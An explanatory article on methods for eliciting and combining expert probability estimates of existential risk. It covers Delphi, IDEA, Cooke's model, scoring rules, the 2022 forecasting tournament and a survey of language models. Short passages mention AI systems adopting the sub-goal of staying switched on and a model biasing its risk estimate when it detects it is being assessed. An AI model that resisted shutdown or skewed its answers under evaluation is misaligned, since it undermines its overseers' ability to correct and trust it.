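A *domain expert* works professionally on the hazard and knows things an outsider would have to look up, such as how a pathogen spreads or how AI systems behave when unsupervised. For existential risks, it is often unclear which profession counts. For example, judging whether AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon requires knowledge of both laboratory work and AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in such estimates, where participants said that meaningful answers require both kinds of knowledge and that very few people have both.

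Experts' estimates of a risk also partly reflect the beliefs that led them to choose their field. A student who believes that AI may kill everyone has a strong reason to become a safety researcher, while one who finds the idea silly may work on making AI more powerful.

People who know how to build AI also may not know the arguments that it is dangerous. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. About 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

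The people who knew these ideas tended to be more worried. Of the respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" well (it means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. The data fit this, but they would look the same if worried people were more likely to read about AI safety.

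The link is also weak. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Some of the correlation may be due to safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample and mostly came from a single AI safety fellowship. Each respondent also read one of four randomly assigned passages about AI, but any changes of opinion were too small to rule out chance. Since Field asked for agreement with statements, not probabilities, we can't tell how many percentage points greater familiarity with the literature would shift someone's estimate.

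Superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities and usually have no career tied to the hazard, but they often lack technical knowledge. Participants in the workshop thought superforecasters might match specialists on some questions, but were unsure whether superforecasters could judge how much a particular AI capability would help with one step of a cyberattack. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of extinction than domain experts did, so an organiser who invites only one of these groups does much to determine the result.

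A pollster can draw a nearly random sample of the public and say whose opinion she has measured. She can't sample experts on existential risk this way because nobody has a list of them all. Polls can also show which risks voters are willing to accept. But they are much weaker as a source of probabilities, as the college graduates' very different answers to two versions of one question showed.

### Who turns up

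*Selection bias* arises when the people in a sample differ from the group the researcher wants to describe, in a way that affects their answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides an unusually clear example. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better placed to understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

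Attendees filled in the same anonymous survey before and after the event. They chose one of seven probability bands and were told to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both times. Before the talk, their median answer was in the 40–60% band and their mean was 50.5%, counting each answer as the midpoint of its band. Afterwards, the median was in the 60–80% band and the mean was 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher band, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same band.

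The answers given before Soares spoke show that the audience was self-selected. Few people spend an evening on a talk about a book with that title unless the subject already interests them, and many are probably worried about it. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, since AI advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys and only four of the 89 were undergraduates. But it would be badly wrong to report 50% as the view of "people at Harvard".

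| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' answers changed the most. They may have learned something, or they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, who was also one of the survey's two authors. The fall among self-described experts is based on two people's answers and could easily be chance.

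The Harvard results also complicate Field's findings. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who hardly knew them. The talk's title may have attracted worried people at every level of knowledge, which would hide a link between knowledge and worry among people who didn't attend.

*Non-response bias* is the same problem in a survey whose organisers choose whom to invite but not who replies. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, as did about 15% of those Grace and colleagues contacted. Suppose a surveyor invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 would put the risk at 20% and 800 would put it at 1%. If everyone replied, the mean would be 4.8% and the median 1%. But if 45% of the more worried group and only 10% of the others reply, the surveyor gets 90 answers of 20% and 80 of 1%, so the mean is 11% and the median is 20%. The response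 rate is 17%, which looks normal for this kind of survey.

A low response rate doesn't bias the results if people who are worried about existential risk reply as often as people who aren't, but surveyors can't tell from the replies alone whether they did. Surveyors can reduce the bias by leaving the subject out of the invitation and by paying people to answer. They can also keep contacting a random sample of non-respondents until they reply, then check whether their answers differ from those of the original respondents.

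### The Delphi method

Asking several experts is better than asking one because it dilutes each person's biases (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022, *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*). The organiser can then let the experts agree on an answer among themselves or combine their separate answers mathematically. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, described in *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, experts first make their own judgements and then discuss their reasons until they reach a consensus. This risks letting the most senior or stubborn expert decide the answer.

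The *Delphi method* lets experts learn from each other without knowing who said what:

1. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
2. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
3. Each expert keeps or revises her answer.
4. The organisers repeat the exchange once or more, then combine the final answers.

When experts answer anonymously, a junior researcher can more easily contradict a famous professor, and the professor can change his mind without anyone noticing. But experts may also move their estimates towards the middle of the group's simply because it is the middle, and the resulting agreement looks the same as agreement that comes from good arguments.

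*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts, used this method in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts came from 37 countries. They rated 24 risks from AI, but each expert answered only in areas where they claimed relevant knowledge. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts. Between rounds, the organisers showed the experts the distribution of the group's answers and the reasons people had given. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) took part in all three rounds.

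| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% under business as usual. Even with mitigations, it was at least 5% for every risk.

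These numbers are high, but "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to, for example, democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina caused financial losses on that scale in 2005. The 2022 tournament set its threshold at the death of 10% of humanity, about 800 times the Delphi study's million deaths, and its forecasts for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The Delphi figures are therefore not probabilities of an existential catastrophe. The comparison between scenarios is also rough, because the organisers described the mitigations in one sentence and experts may have imagined quite different policies.

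Selection probably raised the figures too. The organisers could trace 826 direct invitations and nominations by colleagues, of which 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. The other experts came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. The organisers warn that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that people may worry most about the risks they work on. Some panels were also small. The panel on environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations, had only 34 experts.

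If people who disagree with the group get tired of a Delphi study and drop out, the answers can move closer together even though nobody has changed her mind. This study also filled in each expert's earlier answers in later rounds. That saved time, but an expert who left an answer unchanged may have done so because she still believed it or just because she wanted to finish.

### The IDEA protocol

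Delphi participants exchange written reasons. The IDEA protocol adds a proper discussion and then sends everyone away to answer again. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe four stages, whose initials give the protocol its name:

- *Investigate.* The experts clarify what the question means, look into it, and give private answers.
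- *Discuss.* A facilitator shows everyone the answers, and the experts examine each other's evidence and reasoning. They don't have to agree.
- *Estimate.* Each expert gives a second private answer.
- *Aggregate.* The organisers combine the second answers mathematically.

For the probability of a single event, the expert gives the lowest plausible probability, then the highest plausible probability, and then her best guess. The best guess comes last because someone who starts with a best guess of 5% tends to stay near it and choose bounds such as 3% and 8%. Thinking about the extremes first makes her consider reasons why the risk could be much lower or higher. Asking for "plausible" bounds discourages people from giving the useless range of 0% to 100%.

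The discussion is especially useful for catching misunderstandings. Carla and Dev, who agreed about every part of the risk but gave 11% and 20%, would soon find out that Dev had assumed no new policies. Without the discussion, an organiser might average their answers and get 15.5%, which is not what either of them believes, with or without that assumption.

Hemming and colleagues also recommend holding back background information until experts have given their first answers, so that they don't anchor on it. Participants in the 2022 tournament instead saw a list of earlier forecasts at the start.

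Some evidence suggests that the protocol works. Its developers tested it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. They found that a single round of discussion made experts' second answers more accurate than their first, and that past performance on similar questions helped identify the most valuable experts. The tournament's questions were about geopolitical events whose outcomes became known, so it is an extrapolation to say that discussion also improves estimates of extinction risk.

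### Cooke's classical model

Cooke's classical model weights experts by their performance on test questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the procedure.

The analyst first collects *seed questions*, whose answers she knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives the three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, and if the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

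The analyst then counts where the truths landed. With *N* seed questions, *sₖ* as the share of truths in bin *k*, and *pₖ* as the share that should be there, she calculates

*T* = 2*N* × the sum over the four bins of *sₖ* ln(*sₖ* / *pₖ*).

*T* is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

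Suppose that three experts each answer 20 seed questions. A well-calibrated expert should have about two truths outside her 5%–95% range.

| Truths in the four bins | Truths outside the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 0.0001 |

The analyst weights each expert by their calibration score multiplied by an *information score*, which rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well by giving very wide ones. She ignores experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, which she sets to maximize the combined forecast's score on the seed questions. The final forecast is the weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions. If the three experts above had equal information scores and all passed the cut-off, the first would get about 90% of the weight, the second nearly 10%, and the third almost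 none.

Such uneven weights are justified only if the test is good. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises an early comparison that favoured Cooke's method over equal weights. The comparison scored the combined forecasts with the same seed questions and formula that had set the weights, which gave Cooke's method an unfair advantage. More seed questions would make the scores more reliable, but experts need time to answer them, as *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes.

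For extinction, the main difficulty is finding any seed questions. They should come from the same subject as the real question, but there are no past human extinctions to ask about. Similarly, Falconer and colleagues point out that a related technique, correcting an expert's estimates using her past errors, is impossible when she has no past estimates with known answers.

An analyst could instead ask about related things. For AI, these might include how well the best models did on certain tests last year, how much a company spent on computing, or how many security incidents it reported. But Beard and colleagues questioned whether success on such questions carries over to unprecedented events. Twenty questions are also far too few to check very small probabilities.

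An expert's errors on questions about AI would also tend to be correlated. If AI advances faster than expected for one year, an expert who didn't foresee this may be wrong about every test score, and the standard formula would treat these errors as many separate mistakes. In Calleo's simulations with related seed questions, a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In Calleo's statistical model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them carries no more information than about 15 independent ones. In three real studies, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil markets and growth, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

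### Combining the numbers

Without seed questions, organisers usually give every expert equal weight. They still have to choose a formula for combining the answers, and for existential risk that choice can change the result more than tenfold. If five experts answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is about 11%.

The *mean* is their sum, 56.11%, divided by five, or 11.2%. The *median* is the middle answer, 1%. For the *geometric mean of odds*, we turn each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), which gives about 0.0001, 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526 and 1. We multiply these odds and take the fifth root, which is about 0.0088. Converting this back into a probability gives about 0.9%.

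| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 50% | 11.2% | 1% | 0.9% |
| The highest becomes 90% | 19.2% | 1% | 1.3% |
| The lowest becomes 0.0001% | 11.2% | 1% | 0.35% |
| The person who said 50% doesn't reply | 1.5% | 0.55% | 0.27% |

The mean is right if we think that one of the five experts has the correct probability and have no idea which, because each then has a 1 in 5 chance of being right and the overall probability of extinction is the mean. It also takes account of a serious warning from a single expert. A government that thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that the risk is 50% should not behave as though the risk were 1%. But one expert supplied 50 of the 56.11 percentage points in the total, so if she mistyped, or meant "I have no idea", the mean is mostly her error.

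The median protects against this because no single respondent can move it far, however extreme their answer. In this example, the highest answer could be 6% or 99%, and the median would still be 1%. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, a minority of respondents also gave very high answers, which made the mean more than three times the median. The Delphi study's figures are means, so its most worried experts pull them up too.

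The geometric mean of odds gives the step from 0.01% to 0.1% about as much weight as the step from 1% to 10%, which suits experts whose answers differ by powers of ten. It also gives the same result whether we combine the answers before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose all five experts learn of a finding that is three times as probable if extinction is coming as if it isn't. Each should triple her odds, which also triples their geometric mean and raises the combined probability to 2.6%. With the ordinary mean, the order changes the result. Combining the five revised answers gives 18.4%, while revising the original mean gives 27.5%.

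We use odds because the geometric means of the probabilities of extinction and survival don't add up to 100%. For these five experts, they are 0.76% and 86%, which add up to only about 87%.

The geometric mean of odds gives very small answers a lot of influence, which is a drawback because people are especially bad at distinguishing such small numbers. In the table, changing one answer from 0.01% to 0.0001% cuts the result by more than half.

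None of the formulas corrects for a biased sample. When the most worried expert doesn't reply, the mean falls from 11.2% to 1.5%, and the other two formulas also give lower figures. All three also represent the group poorly when its members' answers differ by a factor of 5,000. Anyone who publishes a combined figure should at least include the individual answers.

When experts give ranges, the IDEA protocol recommends averaging their lowest, best and highest values separately. The alternative is to turn each expert's range into a full distribution and then mix the distributions. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* reports mixed evidence on whether simple averaging does as well, but calls it reasonable because it is easy to carry out and explain.

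### Language models as respondents

Language models cost little to survey, always reply, and don't drop out between rounds. On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked 241 of them, from 33 developers, for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. The models had no web access, and each gave a probability, a range, a cause and a short explanation. Kauk repeated every request five times at each reasoning level the model offered.

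| | Language models | AI researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The models' answers were much closer together than the researchers' were. Averaging five answers from each model narrowed the spread a little, because a model's answers vary from one request to the next. Judging by how consistent the repeated answers were, single answers would spread roughly a quarter wider, still far less than the researchers' did. The models also mostly gave the same cause, loss of control over AI, which appeared in 88% of answers at the default settings.

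The models' agreement on 10% is less impressive than it would be among 241 people who had reached that figure independently, because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing. Those collections probably include the survey that the question came from and other published estimates. Developers also train the models in similar ways to give measured answers on contested subjects. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, polls, experts, researchers, scholars or forecasters, and others may have drawn on these without mentioning them. Kauk therefore thinks the 10% is unlikely to be an independent judgement.

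The effect on the evidence is easy to calculate. If the errors of *n* respondents all have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, their average is only as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two. With 0.9, they are worth 1.1, and another thousand models would add almost nothing. We can't measure the real correlation of their errors, because nobody knows the right answer, but models that share training data probably share many mistakes.

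The same formula applies to people. Experts who have read the same book or seen each other's estimates count as fewer independent sources than their number suggests. But their estimates differ, so they haven't all copied the same figure.

More expensive models gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. Expensive models are usually more capable, so better judgement may lead to higher estimates, but price is only a rough guide to capability, and expensive models may also differ in their training. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones but didn't give higher estimates. Longer reasoning hardly changed a model's best estimate, though it raised the top of its range.

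Jackson and colleagues also warn that using AI to estimate the risk from AI is circular. A model might bias its answer if it detects that the danger of systems like itself is being assessed, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check the answer against. They don't rule out using models, because human experts are scarce and expensive. Some researchers already use models to simulate experts estimating individual steps of a cyberattack, and the workshop's participants found it promising that in some studies such estimates closely matched those of human experts or known answers. For AI risk, though, nobody has shown that models' estimates are accurate, and the human experts they might imitate disagree with one another. For tasks like estimating the steps of a cyberattack, Jackson and colleagues suggest putting models through the same structured procedures as people, including Delphi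 rounds, with human experts overseeing the result.

To test whether the models' answer of 10% repeats published estimates, Kauk proposes training models without those estimates and asking them the same question. If the answer were still 10%, it couldn't be copied from those estimates, although it might reflect other assumptions from the same body of writing.

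## Running a forecasting tournament on outcomes nobody can score

Forecasting tournaments use prizes to try to make people think hard about a question and say what they really believe, which no formula for combining answers can do. People forecast many events, the organisers wait to see what happens, and whoever came closest wins money and a reputation. If humanity dies out, nobody can be paid for predicting it, so the organisers have to base rewards on something other than the outcome. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the largest attempt to do this.

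### Scoring rules

Tournament organisers use a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true credence. If the prize instead went to whoever put the highest probability on what happened, someone who thought an event 70% likely would do best to answer 100%.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes that the probability is *q* and reports *p*, her expected score is

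*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Her answer has no effect on the last term, and the term before it is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. A perfect score is 0, and a forecast of 30% for an event that happens scores −1.2. On average, reporting *p* while believing *q* costs her

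*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)),

which is also zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise.

Both rules reward honesty, but they treat errors about small probabilities very differently.

| True chance | Forecast | Expected cost, Brier | Expected cost, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.9% | 0.000081 | 0.00016 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.000001 | infinite |

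Under the Brier score, reporting a 0.1% risk as 1% adds the same expected penalty as giving a fair coin a 50.9% chance of landing heads. If a tournament deducted $1,000 per point, either error would add about 8 cents to the forecaster's average loss, which is too little to encourage careful thought. Under the logarithmic score, overstating the risk adds about 40 times as much expected penalty as the error about the coin.

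Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) therefore recommend logarithmic scoring rules in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, their design paper for such tournaments. Under these rules, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which she can't offset with good forecasts elsewhere. They consider that sensible when mistakes can do so much harm.

Some scholars want to penalise underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates. But if an organiser multiplies the Brier penalty by ten whenever the event happens, a forecaster who believes the risk is 1% gets her best expected score by reporting about 9%, and readers will take 9% for her real opinion. Karger and colleagues would rather collect honest forecasts and let policymakers decide afterwards how much worse it is to miss a catastrophe than to raise a false alarm.

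### Why nobody can collect

A scoring rule can reward honesty only if the forecaster expects to receive her score whatever happens. After extinction, nobody is left to pay or collect the prize. A forecaster who cares only about the prize should therefore put the probability of extinction at 0%, whatever she believes, because that answer scores best in every future where she could be paid.

Prediction markets have the same problem. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents suggests a probability of about 20%. But a contract that pays $1 after human extinction is worthless even to someone who is certain that extinction is coming, so its price would stay near zero at any level of risk. Karger and colleagues prefer polls of forecasters to markets for other reasons too. Polls tend to do better on questions that take months or years to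 resolve, and they make it easier to spot skilled forecasters.

Bettors can get around the problem by paying one side in advance. Suppose Elena thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction in the next ten years, and Farid thinks it is 1%. Farid gives Elena $100 today, which she can spend before the catastrophe she fears, and she pays him back a larger sum if humanity is still here in ten years. Ignoring interest, Elena breaks even if she repays $111 and Farid breaks even if he gets $101, so a repayment of $105 suits them both.

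However, their tenfold disagreement about extinction is worth only about one percentage point of interest a year. Farid's doubts about whether Elena will pay him back could easily matter more. Elena also has no reason to offer Farid more than a bank charges, since she wouldn't have to repay the bank after extinction either. For smaller risks, we can learn almost nothing from the bet. If Elena's estimate fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, her break-even repayment would change by 9 cents.

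### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues propose a substitute called *reciprocal scoring*, which pays skilled forecasters for predicting the judgments of other skilled forecasters. The organisers randomly divide the forecasters into two teams. Each person makes a forecast, and her prize shrinks with the square of the distance between her answer and the other team's median. The organisers can pay her within days, even if the question is about the next century.

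They use a small game to explain why this could reward honest work. Anna, Bob and Charlie each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. With no effort, they would each say 0. A quick search would suggest 100 million, and serious modelling would suggest 500 million. If all three give the same number, nobody gains by changing their own answer, so they could settle on 0. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will do the modelling whatever they do, they have to do it too to match her.

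The game assumes that at least one person works in good faith, and that people who work hard on the question arrive at the same answer. The second assumption is doubtful for extinction. Elena believes the risk is 10%, but she may expect the other team's median to be 2%. If she wants only the prize, she should answer 2%.

Karger and colleagues also present a model in which forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. Elena's best answer is then a weighted average,

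(*α* × her own estimate + *π* × the answer she expects from others) / (*α* + *π*),

where *α* is how much she cares about being right and *π* is the size of the prize. In the model, everyone receives unbiased evidence about the same truth, so she expects the others to agree with her on average. The two estimates are then equal, and a larger prize just makes her work harder. If she expects others to say 2%, though, she answers 6% when *α* and *π* are equal and 4% when *π* is three times as large. The larger prize moves her answer further from what she believes.

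Critics can object that reciprocal scoring rewards consensus instead of truth. Karger and colleagues reply that organisers can make a forecaster's honest estimate the best guide to what others will say. Organisers would recruit superforecasters, whose records give each team reason to expect careful work from the other, and keep team membership anonymous to prevent collusion. Large teams would also give forecasters a reason to use unusual information. If a forecaster finds an important article in an obscure language, and each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it too, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it.

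Karger and others found in 2021 that people who predicted each other's forecasts were often as accurate as people who predicted the events directly, but researchers could check this only on short-range questions. Karger's group calls reciprocal scores a "silver standard" and admits that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

They also say that the method only works if forecasters don't know each other's starting views. This will be harder to arrange in future tournaments, because participants could copy the published medians from the 2022 tournament instead of doing the research.

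### Peer prediction and self-resolving markets

Reciprocal scoring is a form of *peer prediction*, which pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest version pays two respondents when their answers match, which encourages anyone with an unusual opinion to hide it. John Maynard Keynes imagined a newspaper contest with a similar incentive, where readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

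Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", published in 2004, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each respondent gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Her own answer then earns

ln(actual share who gave that answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. She earns a further amount for predicting the shares accurately.

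Suppose the question is whether the risk of extinction by 2100 is above 1%. Everyone predicts that 25% of the group will say yes and 75% will say no, but 40% say yes and 60% say no. Each person who said yes scores ln(40/25), or 0.47, and each person who said no scores ln(60/75), or −0.22. The minority scores higher, so the rule doesn't simply reward agreement.

People expect to earn more by answering honestly if they start from the same background beliefs and treat their own opinions as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes that the risk is above 1% will expect this belief to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, so she expects to earn more by saying yes. But an answer can also be more common than predicted because many people have read the same mistaken book. And if everyone already knows from a published survey that 40% will say yes, the predicted and actual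 shares are equal, so neither answer earns anything and honesty is not rewarded.

A *self-resolving market* uses its own final price in place of the outcome. Traders take turns to change the price, and after each trade a computer decides at random whether to close the market. The organisers then pay each trader for how much she improved on the previous price, using the final price *r* as if it were the true probability. If she moves the price from *p* to *p′*, she earns

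*r* ln(*p′*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *p′*)/(1 − *p*)).

For example, suppose the organisers pay $1,000 per point and Elena moves the price from 1% to 3%. If the final price is 4%, she earns about $24. If later traders return it to 1%, she loses about $9. The last few traders get a flat fee because there is no later price to compare theirs with.

The mechanism relies on later traders knowing more, since they see every earlier price and also have their own information. If Elena expects them to be honest and to weigh the evidence as she does, the final price she expects equals her own credence, so she does best by trading to that price. But honest trading is only one possible equilibrium. Traders who all expect the market to close at some famous estimate can make it close there. Closing the market at random makes the final price harder to steer, because nobody knows which trade will be last,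 but it doesn't prevent this shared expectation.

### The tournament's design

The 2022 tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts had worked or published on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats or existential risk in general. Some announcements swap the numbers of superforecasters and experts. In their post, the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar give 80 superforecasters, but also write that 88 superforecasters answered the tournament's questions about AI.

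The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. They worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and wrote down their reasons.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, so that the two groups could argue with each other.
4. Each mixed team read another team's arguments, and participants made their final revisions.

The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions. When recruiting, they asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

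The organisers could score short-range forecasts by waiting for the outcomes, and 38 questions have since resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. For dates after 2030, they used a version of reciprocal scoring. Each person gave her own forecast, then separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and her reciprocal score depended only on those predictions. A forecaster could therefore answer 10% for herself and 2% for the others without losing money, but she also earned nothing for making her own answer honest.

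The tournament also rewarded persuasion. In their design paper, Karger and colleagues proposed measuring an argument by how much it improved its readers' Brier scores. If an argument lowers a reader's forecast from 30% to 20% and the event doesn't happen, her Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.04 and the argument scores 0.05. If the event does happen, her Brier score worsens from 0.49 to 0.64 and the argument scores −0.15. This rewards people for being both convincing and right, but it again requires an outcome. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament experimented with bonuses for people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

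Some readers suspected that superforecasters gave low estimates because nobody can win a prize after extinction. Astral Codex Ten doubts this, partly because most of the money rewarded other things, and partly because forecasters would gain too little from adjusting such small probabilities. For example, if humanity survives to 2030, a forecaster who gave a 0.02% risk of extinction by then would have a Brier score only 0.00000004 worse than one who gave zero. The organisers mostly relied on people with good records to be honest.

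### The median forecasts

The experts' medians were higher than the superforecasters' for catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity killed) as well as for extinction.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, all causes | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction, all causes | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
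| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |

The institute's announcement describes the two groups as furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. For extinction, the gap on nuclear war is smaller mostly because both groups' estimates are small. The experts' estimate was about seven times the superforecasters' for nuclear war and eight times for AI, so the disagreement wasn't limited to AI.

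The superforecasters ranked the hazards differently for catastrophe and for extinction:

| Superforecasters' median by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |

In the group's median forecasts, nuclear war is the most likely of these risks to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI is the most likely to kill nearly everyone. Dividing the median probability of extinction by that of catastrophe gives about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear war. Because these are ratios of group medians, they only roughly indicate how likely a forecaster thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. Astral Codex Ten suggests that participants rated AI as more dangerous to survivors because it could hunt them down.

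The figures for pathogens come from a survey held after the tournament. The funders worried that discussing engineered diseases would spread dangerous information, so the organisers left that question out of the main event.

The superforecasters' median extinction probabilities for individual causes add up to 0.47%, less than half their 1% median for all causes. Medians don't have to add up to the median for the total, which the organisers asked about in a separate question. Some forecasters may also have allowed for unlisted hazards.

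The two groups disagreed about the probabilities, but both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce these risks.

People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from all causes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports median estimates of 0.4% for the fifth of superforecasters who predicted other participants' forecasts best and 7% for the fifth who predicted them worst. For experts, the corresponding medians are 1.1% and 32%.

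*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that the participants who best predicted other people's views probably understood their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to trust their lower estimates. A simpler explanation is that people assume others think roughly as they do. Someone whose own estimate is close to the medians would then predict other people's views well without understanding anybody's arguments, while someone who believes in a 32% risk would predict them badly because most participants' estimates were much lower.

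The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar add that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The top fifth of AI experts was five people, so their median of 0.24% for extinction from AI is weak evidence about what the most perceptive experts think.

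### Why almost nobody changed their mind

The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead to a shared estimate. Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts, and even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament ended, and in May 2023 the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that they mostly didn't.

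In the 2025 journal paper, Karger and colleagues argue that this would be puzzling if participants had carefully weighed each argument as evidence. They suggest that people instead looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when they faced less risk of embarrassment. Forecasters soon have to face their errors about next year, but will probably never have to face their errors about 2100.

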